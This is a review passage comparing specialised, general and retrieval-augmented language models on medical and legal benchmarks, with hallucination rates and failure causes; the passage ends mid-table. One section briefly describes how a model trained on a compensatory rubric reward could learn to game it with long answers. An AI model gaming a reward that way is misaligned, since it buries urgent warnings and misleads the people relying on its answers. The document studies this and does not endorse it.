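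The table gives the results as percentages of all pairings of a medical model with a set of questions.

| Questions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
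| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

Without the two precautions, the 9.0% in the first row becomes 74.2%. Part of that increase arises because there are almost no ties without a statistical test. Two equally good models would then each "win" about half the time, so 50% rather than zero would indicate no effect.

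Many of the losses may be due more to how the models answered than to gaps in their medical knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to the letters of the answer options, losses in the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, though wins rose only to 16.9%. When BioMedGPT-LM-7B could write freely, it lost to its base model on every set of clinical notes, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When restricted to letters, it beat the base model on half of the sets.

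Medical pre-training raised scores by an average of only 1.6 points when the medical and general-purpose models were both fine-tuned on the same knowledge questions. One likely reason is that most of the medical models learned mainly from PubMed, which was often already in the general-purpose models' training data. The models are old and the test used only closed questions, so the results may not apply to the long answers that doctors get from current tools.

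### Newer models show clearer but uneven gains

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on a collection of 30 medical benchmarks and found that most recent medical models beat their base models. Their main score is a weighted win rate, which compares models with one another and is not the share of questions answered correctly. These are the results on tasks with answers that a program can check:

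| Base model | Medical model | Base score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The evidence from Google's MedGemma models is the easiest to interpret. Baichuan-M2 had also learned to reason at length before answering, which its base model had not, so its gain combines the effects of two kinds of training. A newer general-purpose model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, then scored slightly higher, at 0.559. On open-ended questions, both Baichuan models scored higher than the Qwen3 models (0.476 to 0.413 and 0.568 to 0.516), though language models graded those answers.

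Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Warner and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, which made the comparison less fair. They removed some of the unfairness by accepting right answers in unexpected formats. General-purpose models still came first on both kinds of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best where a program could check the answers, and GPT-5.2 did best on open-ended questions.

A medically trained model's advantage over a general one can shrink when both are given the relevant evidence. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. From memory, MedGemma 27B scored 2.17 out of 5 and Gemma 27B scored 1.77. When given the abstracts of all the pooled studies, they scored 2.72 and 2.58, a difference within the margin of error. With ordinary search results, the gap was between 0.15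 and 0.31, so medical training may still help when the search is imperfect.

The benefit also depends on the model's size. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained three models on 7.3 million German medical documents from the web and then blended each with its original version. Average accuracy on German medical questions rose by 6.7 and 6.2 points for two models with about 7 billion parameters, but by 3.0 points for one with 24 billion. The larger model still scored higher without medical training (71.9%) than the better small model did with it (65.3%). A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers therefore has more to gain from this training than one that can use a large model.

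### How domain training can backfire

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues asked a model many factual questions to find out which ones it could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions that contained different shares of new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the others, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

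A likely explanation is that each unknown fact trains the model to guess, because its earlier training does not support the answer. The experiment used short questions on general knowledge, so the size of the effect in law or medicine is uncertain. Still, a law firm should be wary of fine-tuning a model on questions about its newest or most obscure cases, and would probably do better to put those cases in a collection that the model can search.

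Continued pre-training carries a related risk, because a model's style can change faster than its knowledge. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) saved 18 versions of each of eight small Qwen models during German medical training. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) compared the saved versions' answers with the original models', and multiple-choice questions measured knowledge. The judge's ratings reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy.

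With so few models, the difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the judge's separate scores support it, since clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early while factuality kept rising. A developer who stops training when the judge's ratings level off may release a model that sounds like a doctor but still makes medical errors that more training could have corrected.

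Narrow training can also damage skills that aren't needed for the new text. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, was the only model in the comparison by Jeong and colleagues that did better than its base model on medical knowledge both with and without worked examples. But on clinical notes, it did worse than its base model more often than it did better.

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) found that BioMistral also struggled to correct its own answers. The researchers asked it and four general-purpose models 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries, then told each model to look for a mistake in its answer and correct it. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.9% for a small DeepSeek model, but only from 48.1% to 50.4% for BioMistral, a gain that could be due to chance. BioMistral could not follow the instruction to identify its mistake and often produced unrelated biomedical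 text.

Liao and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to BioMistral's input limit of about 4,000 tokens, because long hospital notes left little room for the instructions. They did not run the original Mistral model through the same procedure, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the medical training.

Developers can limit this kind of damage by blending the specialised model with its original version. In their German experiments of April 2026, Doll and colleagues found that blending partly restored a medical model's ability to follow instructions, but the blended models still had some new faults, such as mixing languages and writing at greater length. They also used blending in their later experiments with Qwen models and saw no catastrophic loss of general skills.

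### Doctors' rubrics and the risk of training towards the test

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how models handle realistic conversations about health. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with positive points for what a good answer should contain and negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. The score for an answer is:

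Score = points earned / total of the positive points available

GPT-4.1 marks which points an answer has earned. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's judgements matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors' matched each other's.

Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3, according to OpenAI. On a harder subset, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 scored 31.6%. All three are general-purpose models, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from any medical training and how much from better general reasoning.

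In 2026 OpenAI introduced a successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions clinicians ask in their work. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, according to Wizwand's list of published results, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 59 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. By July 2026 the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

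These scores do not compare companies on equal terms. According to OpenAI's summary of the benchmark, which Wizwand reproduces, the selection favoured cases on which recent OpenAI models did poorly. That probably lowers those models' scores relative to their rivals'. It may also exaggerate the next OpenAI model's improvement, since some of the selected failures will have been chance errors that do not recur.

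A rubric's weaknesses matter more when developers use it as a training reward as well as a test. Suppose a rubric for a question about starting metformin gives 6 points for the right dose, 8 for checking kidney function, 4 for side effects and 2 for taking the drug with food. An answer that leaves out only the kidney check still gets 12 of 20 points, or 60%. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The Chinese benchmark it introduces instead requires an answer to reach a threshold of coverage.

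Compensatory scoring also favours long answers, because each extra sentence may earn another point. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. A model trained on unadjusted scores could learn to give so much sensible advice that the one urgent warning is easy to miss.

A developer can fit a system to a test even without training the model. *MDIA* presents a system of several cooperating agents, built on a general-purpose model without fine-tuning. Wizwand's list shows three versions in May 2026, scoring 57.75, 61.66 and 62.72 on the same 525 cases. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, but only new cases could show how much. *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells models.

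Rubrics still seem a better reward than a judge's general preference. In the experiments with Qwen models, HealthBench scores tracked the multiple-choice results more closely than they tracked the judge's favorable early scores. Only two of the eight models finished with higher HealthBench scores than their original versions, and those two had the clearest gains in knowledge. Doll and colleagues recommend combining a judge's scores with separate tests of knowledge during training.

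### Which tasks favour a specialist?

Some of the largest gains from specialisation are in sorting documents. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a Cambridge Judge Business School white paper by Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, compared RegGenome's small specialised model with large general-purpose models at classifying regulatory documents under a two-level scheme of categories. The specialised model beat the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points on documents about money laundering. On cryptocurrency documents, it led general-purpose models by 21 points.

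The white paper also gives these leads as relative gains of 38% and 72%. Together, the figures imply that the specialist model scored roughly 58 against 42 on money laundering and 50 against 29 on cryptocurrency, so it was far ahead but still made many mistakes. The leading general-purpose models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as the specialist did. The specialist cost about one-eightieth as much to run.

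Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop were testing their own model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. Much of their model's advantage may also have come from learning one particular set of categories. When they trained another version on several sets of categories and tested it on sets it had not been trained on, it scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for Mistral 3 Instruct, an open general-purpose model.

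The Cambridge task resembles CLIP, in which models label follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. Both tasks have a fixed set of labels and conventions for applying them, which a general-purpose model may not be able to work out from a prompt. A few labelled examples can help more than extensive medical knowledge. On CLIP, every fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, even when trained on only five discharge summaries.

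Specialised training can also help more when general-purpose models have seen little relevant text. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and broken sentences, and privacy rules keep most of them off the public web. Published case law and medical research are much easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues warn that continued pre-training on public data may add little, because general-purpose models may have already learned from it.

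Legal research is a less promising task for a small specialist model because the possible answers do not fit a fixed list and the deciding case may be newer than the model's training data. But a specialist can handle one step of a larger job. In one Cambridge test, the small model made the classification decisions and a general-purpose model extracted the relevant text. Together they processed 64% more money-laundering documents correctly than a system built on the best general-purpose model alone.

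## How far does retrieval reduce errors in legal research?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both have AI tools that search their vast collections of legal texts. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, said in a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in 2024, in the first preregistered study of commercial legal research tools.

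### How the 2024 test worked

The test had 202 questions. Magesh and colleagues took 40 of them word for word from existing legal tests and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools failed.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Has a state court decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if its ruling never mentions the claim's basis in federal law? |
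| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 without a search tool. They told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more often.

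The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as accurate if it was true, relevant and properly supported. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply or gave no citations for key points.

A long answer counted as hallucinated if it contained one false sentence, and a true answer could count as accurate even if it covered only part of the question. A fourth reviewer graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

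### Fewer errors, partly because of fewer answers

These are the results in percent. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and follows from the other figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20 | 62 | 17 | 45 |

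All three tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. But the answers that Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so those two products reduced errors largely by answering fewer questions. Only Lexis+ AI both answered many questions and had a clearly lower error rate. With 202 questions, its 17% error rate has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the gap between it and Westlaw's tool is too large to be due to sampling chance.

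The comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closest to testing the same model with and without search, but the product also had its own instructions and checks. Lexis+ AI's lead may also be partly due to training. LexisNexis' chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company tuned its models on hundreds of thousands of answers rated by its legal experts (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024).

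Answer length also matters, because one false sentence is enough for a whole answer to count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If every word carried the same risk of error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%. On that rough assumption, length explains a little under half of the gap between the two products' hallucination rates.

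Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, but also common on general research questions, including ones from bar exams. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, partly because, on these questions alone, graders counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no pertinent sources.

### Four causes of failure

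Magesh and colleagues sorted the likely causes of the hallucinations into four types. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
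| Model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Retrieval can return the wrong passage. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure ruling by another judge. The search had probably matched "Luther", the plaintiff's name, and "judge", a word that appears nine times in the short ruling.

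Legal research tools can cite sources that do not apply. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. In another answer, it described *Arturo D.*, a California decision that allowed police to search a car for a driver's documents, as good law and supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. Both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool can also confuse levels of court. Westlaw's tool attributed a ruling to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit when only a panel of its judges had made it, and the full court had since overruled the panel.

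Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Ask Practical Law AI accepted a false premise when asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She joined the majority, but the tool attributed her "dissent" to her views on international copyright. This well-known example came from a trial run and is not counted in the results, where such failures were rare. When the tools answered false-premise questions, they more often corrected the mistake. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can.

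A legal research tool can misstate a case's holding, which is what the court decides, as opposed to what it describes or discusses. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank does not get back "any part" of a fraudulent loan merely by receiving the collateral. Westlaw's tool cited the case for the opposite rule. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recounted a company's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property in an online game, and the tool presented this as the court's position. Better search could not have prevented either error, because the tool had already found the right case.

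One safeguard may even have made errors harder to spot. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case that carried Westlaw's red warning flag. Users would then have seen the overruled rule without the warning.

### Why similar wording is not legal relevance

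A case can decide a client's legal question even when its facts are different from the client's. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case from 1932, concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. Butler and Butler point out that judges around the world cite it on points of law that have nothing to do with snails or ginger beer. A search for text that resembles the client's problem may therefore miss the case the lawyer needs.

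Search programs can also return cases that resemble a question but don't help answer it. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested search programs on Canadian case law. One question came from a person whose former partner kept coming back into the house uninvited, and two of the systems returned a murder case in which police had entered the suspect's home without permission. Both texts describe an unwanted entry, but the case is about the limits on police powers and doesn't help with an intruding ex-partner.

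Even a passage on the right issue may carry no authority. Its authority depends on which court decided the case, when and where, and what other courts have done since, and the passage often contains none of this information. Judgments also set out arguments that the court goes on to reject and old rules that it is about to abolish, so an extract may state a rule clearly but omit the sentence that rejects it. Some questions require reading several cases together. No case has decided a new question, but a search program will still return whatever comes closest.

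A publisher can address part of this problem with data about each case. Pfeifer told LawSites that Lexis+ AI used a network of citations between cases and checked citations with Shepard's, LexisNexis' service for tracking whether a case is still good law. Magesh and colleagues suggest recording precedents and holdings more explicitly and expanding the user's question before searching. These measures would do less to prevent the misread holdings that dominated Westlaw's errors.

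### The dispute over the first version

The version Stanford released in May 2024 covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, but not Westlaw's tool. Critics said the study had compared two different kinds of product, because Lexis+ AI searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' own guides, checklists and templates. A law firm's head of knowledge services put the Ginsburg question to Westlaw's tool and got the right answer.

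Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* argued that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its source material, which included many of the study's questions. That is a fair explanation for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but it does not explain why so many of the rest were wrong. Magesh and colleagues also note that the company marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research.

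The researchers had wanted to test Westlaw's tool from the start. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford authors, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had not granted any of their three requests for access. The two sides still differ on when the company provided it. Thomson Reuters says it did so in the days before publication, but according to the journal article, access came after the first results were out.

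LexisNexis used the first version of the study in its marketing. Its announcement, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, claimed that the tool did so at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. When the researchers added Westlaw's tool, the highest accuracy among Thomson Reuters' tools roughly doubled, from about 20% to 42%, but so did the highest hallucination rate, from 17% to 33%.

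Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. Both results may be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But Dahn's reply included neither the questions nor the grading rules, so outsiders could not check the 90% figure.

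Pfeifer's defence depended on the word "linked", which he said means that the company has matched a citation in Lexis+ AI to a document in its collection. This prevents invented cases, which have embarrassed lawyers in court, but a real case can still be the wrong one, as *Luther v. Locke* was. He also objected that the study treated retrieval systems as interchangeable. The study's results support this objection, because two systems built for the same job had very different error rates.

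All these figures describe products from the first half of 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool just after the researchers finished testing the first, and the models behind such products have improved greatly since, so the error rates should not be applied to tools on sale now. The causes of the errors are likely to last longer, because courts will continue to overrule cases and describe arguments they reject.

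### Legal databases against the open web

*VLAIR* (October 2025), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested newer products in July 2025. It compared three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions and model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

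Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT on sources, which adds 2.4 points to the overall score.

ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the study compares two kinds of retrieval rather than retrieval with memory. On these questions, a specialised legal database improved the citations but not the correctness of the answers. When a question depended on the most recent information, ChatGPT did better on sources than the legal tools, which often search only their own collections.

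Each question named the body of law to search, such as federal case law, which made the search easier than usual. Graders gave two points out of three to an answer with minor errors, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of mistakes. Magesh and colleagues would have counted any false statement as a hallucination. The two studies therefore cannot show how much legal tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

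The lawyers' lower score also needs careful interpretation, because their shorter answers lost marks for omitting points in the model answers, but fewer of them scored zero. One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities sales and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because their answers treated the question as being about real estate or missed the right provisions.

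Vals AI also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their average margin was 9 points. Those figures would give AI an overall lead of about 21 points, but the reported lead is 5 to 9 points, so the margins on individual questions are best left aside.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal tools perform as a group. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the tested companies is its customer.

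### Does the search or the answering model matter more?

Outsiders cannot swap the parts of a commercial product one at a time, so researchers build their own systems to do this. Butler and Butler tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models. Their company, Isaacus, sells Kanon 2, the embedding model that performed best, and paid for the benchmark.

| Embedding model | Deciding passage found | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
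|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 (Isaacus) | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 75% | 73% |

The choice of language model had no statistically detectable effect on correctness, but it did affect whether the retrieved passages supported the answers. With either of the weaker search models, GPT-5.2 gave supported answers 9 or 10 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kanon 2, the difference disappeared. Good search seems to have prevented the situations in which GPT-5.2 was most likely to invent something.

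The design favours search by meaning, because Butler and Butler worded their questions to share as little vocabulary as possible with the deciding passages. They did not test a keyword search or run the language models without search. Their experiment shows how much one search model can improve on another, but it does not measure the total benefit of retrieval.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli of the University of Luxembourg got a different result in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). Their benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in English and on Luxembourg's civil code in French. They combined a keyword search and an embedding search with four language models. Software split each answer into factual claims and compared them with a reference answer to compute an F1 score, which falls when an answer makes claims that don't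 match the reference or leaves out claims the reference contains.

| Study | Largest effect of changing the search | Largest effect of changing the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Butler, correctness | 20 points | 1.6 points |
| Das and colleagues, F1 on the GDPR | 0.3 points | 10.5 points |

The figures for Das and colleagues are averages over their published scores. Much of the contrast comes from which components each study tested. Das and colleagues tested language models ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, whereas Butler and Butler compared two leading models. GPT-4o and GPT-5, the two strongest models in the Luxembourg test, differed by less than a point on the GDPR. The collection was also tiny, so even a mediocre search had a fair chance of finding the right article.

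The near-zero effect of search hides two changes that cancelled out. On the GDPR, keyword search found more of the necessary material, and the answers covered about 72% of the reference claims, compared with 62% for embedding search. But a smaller share of what the models wrote matched the reference, about 50% compared with 54%. (The French results are harder to use. The keyword search appears to have found about 65% of the necessary claims with two language models and 90% with the other two, although the language model should not affect that search.)

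Das and colleagues conclude that models more often misread or overgeneralise relevant passages than invent things. With keyword search and GPT-5, 49.6% of the claims about the GDPR matched the reference answer. Another 47.5% did not match it but had support in a relevant passage, and only 1.5% had no support in either the reference or the retrieved text. This second group probably includes many true details that the reference left out, so it does not measure misreading. On the GDPR, the checking software also caught only one of the seven contradictions that a legal expert had marked.

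The Canadian benchmark is a partial check on Isaacus' result. Zhao and colleagues, who received free credits from both Isaacus and Google, used 532 questions phrased as lawyers or members of the public might ask them. At its best setting, Kanon 2 placed 41% of the relevant cases among its first ten results. Google's newer Gemini Embedding 2 placed 46% there, and keyword search only 19%. Kanon 2 therefore did not lead on Canadian cases as it had on Victorian criminal law. Keyword search did far worse here than on the GDPR, probably because everyday questions share few words with judgments. Das and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-4 to generate their questions from the legal texts themselves.

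Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much a better search could help. They first gave three language models passages from only the cases that legal experts had based their answers on, and then gave them ordinary search results instead. Between 58% and 63% of the models' claims matched the experts' answers when the models had the experts' cases, compared with 42% to 49% with ordinary search. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because an answer based on a different but equally good case would match less well.

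The share of claims that the supplied documents supported rose much less, by 2 to 5 points, to between 75% and 80%. The researchers read a sample of 25 unsupported claims from Gemma, the model that did best with the experts' cases. About 42% were reasonable context or conclusions, and 58% were errors, such as a misapplied legal test or "may not" in place of "shall not". If that small sample is typical, about 12% of Gemma's claims were unsupported and wrong even though it had been given the right cases.

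## When does retrieval improve medical answers, and when does it harm them?

The answers to many medical questions have been in textbooks and journals for years, so a general-purpose model has often learned them in training. Retrieval then has less to add than it would for a legal question that depends on a single recent case, and it can still give the model misleading text.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025, revised December 2026), Kim, Sohn and colleagues looked for the points where answering with retrieval goes wrong. Doctors and medical students traced each fact needed for a good answer from the search results to the finished text. The researchers then repaired the two weakest stages and tested the result on nine models.

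### How 18 experts graded 800 answers

The study used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. For the answers with retrieval, an embedding model trained on medical searches picked 16 passages from a collection of PubMed abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues based this set-up on 35 published studies, so it represents common practice.

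They scored everything against 1,924 "must-have statements", nearly ten per question, each a single fact that an adequate answer has to contain. Physicians had already marked these statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from experts' explanations, and its choices matched a medical student's on 81% of a sample.

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgements |
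|---|---|---|
| Search | Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,784 |
| Citation | Does this reference come from this passage? | 26,032 |
| Factual accuracy | Is this statement in the answer true? | 15,970 |
| Completeness | Does the answer contain this must-have statement? | 7,696 |

Nine medical students made the first two kinds of judgement. Nine residents and clinical fellows made the other two, without knowing which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The experts agreed well on most tasks but only moderately on factual accuracy (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so small differences on that measure mean little.

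### Where the evidence got lost

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. On average, the passages for a question supported 40.7% of its must-have statements, so retrieval failed to supply evidence for more than half of them.

The search covered fewer of the must-have statements for exam questions (27.8%) than for patients' questions (53.6%). An exam question typically describes symptoms and asks for a diagnosis or a next step, and the passage with the deciding fact may look nothing like that description. The search could also fail on simple questions. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, which Llama worked into its answer.

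The models then made poor use of what the search had found:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Must-have statements supported by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |

Kim and colleagues looked up a sample of the references in the last row. They could not confirm the existence of 13% of the references from GPT-4o and 77% of those from Llama.

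Retrieval did not make either model's answers more accurate in this test. The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statement fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval. That is a drop of 12 answers out of 200, and chance may explain part of it. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Completeness, measured by must-have statements, hardly changed for GPT-4o but fell by 5.3 points for Llama.

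### Why a model leaves out what it could have said

The next table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers covered, without and then with retrieval, in percent.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

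The last row is the easiest to interpret. The passages contained nothing on these points, but Llama covered 46.7% of them from its training alone. With 16 passages about other things in its input, it covered 39.4%, about one-sixth fewer. The first two rows are harder to interpret because the points are grouped using the finished answer. A model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, so the grouping itself produces some of the rise in the first row.

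The omissions probably occur because a language model bases each word on everything in its input. Sixteen passages make the model more likely to repeat their subjects and wording, and less likely to state a fact that none of them mentions. Answers are also limited in length, so a sentence drawn from a passage may replace one drawn from training. Kim and colleagues did not test these explanations. They did instruct the models to cite sources in both versions, so that instruction cannot be the whole cause.

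Poor passages can also introduce errors. GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug but had not looked at which doses are safe. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were true, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's rates were much closer, at 97.1% and 95.2%.

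*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant text more directly, using 100 research questions for which an LLM judge had confirmed that the search results contained the answer. Llama-3.1-70B got 41% right without retrieval and 66% with passages from a keyword search. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, it got 26%, which is worse than random guessing among the three possible answers of yes, no and maybe. The extra text may have pushed the model towards "maybe" or upset the format of its answers. Qwen2.5-72B did not benefit even from the relevant passages. Its score fell from 38% without retrieval to 35% with them, and to 25% when the unrelated documents were added.

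### Two repairs, one of them trained

Kim and colleagues applied one known remedy to the search and another to the passages it returns.

In *query reformulation*, the model first answers the question without retrieval and explains its reasoning. The software then uses that draft as the search query instead of the original question. A draft that names a suspected disease resembles passages about the disease more closely than a list of symptoms does.

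*Evidence filtering* removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. The researchers made the filter by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages from the first part of the study, using the experts' judgements as labels. The filter checked the 256 top-ranked passages and kept up to 32. If it kept none, the model answered without any passages.

The filter combines the two approaches to reliability, because it is part of the surrounding system but was itself trained for the domain. In cross-validation, training raised its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.62. GPT-4o, which worked from a prompt as the untrained model did, scored 0.44. Sorting passages into relevant and irrelevant is a task with fixed labels, and small specialist models have done well on such tasks elsewhere.

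The table shows results on 2,374 questions from five public medical tests. The first column gives accuracy in percent, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
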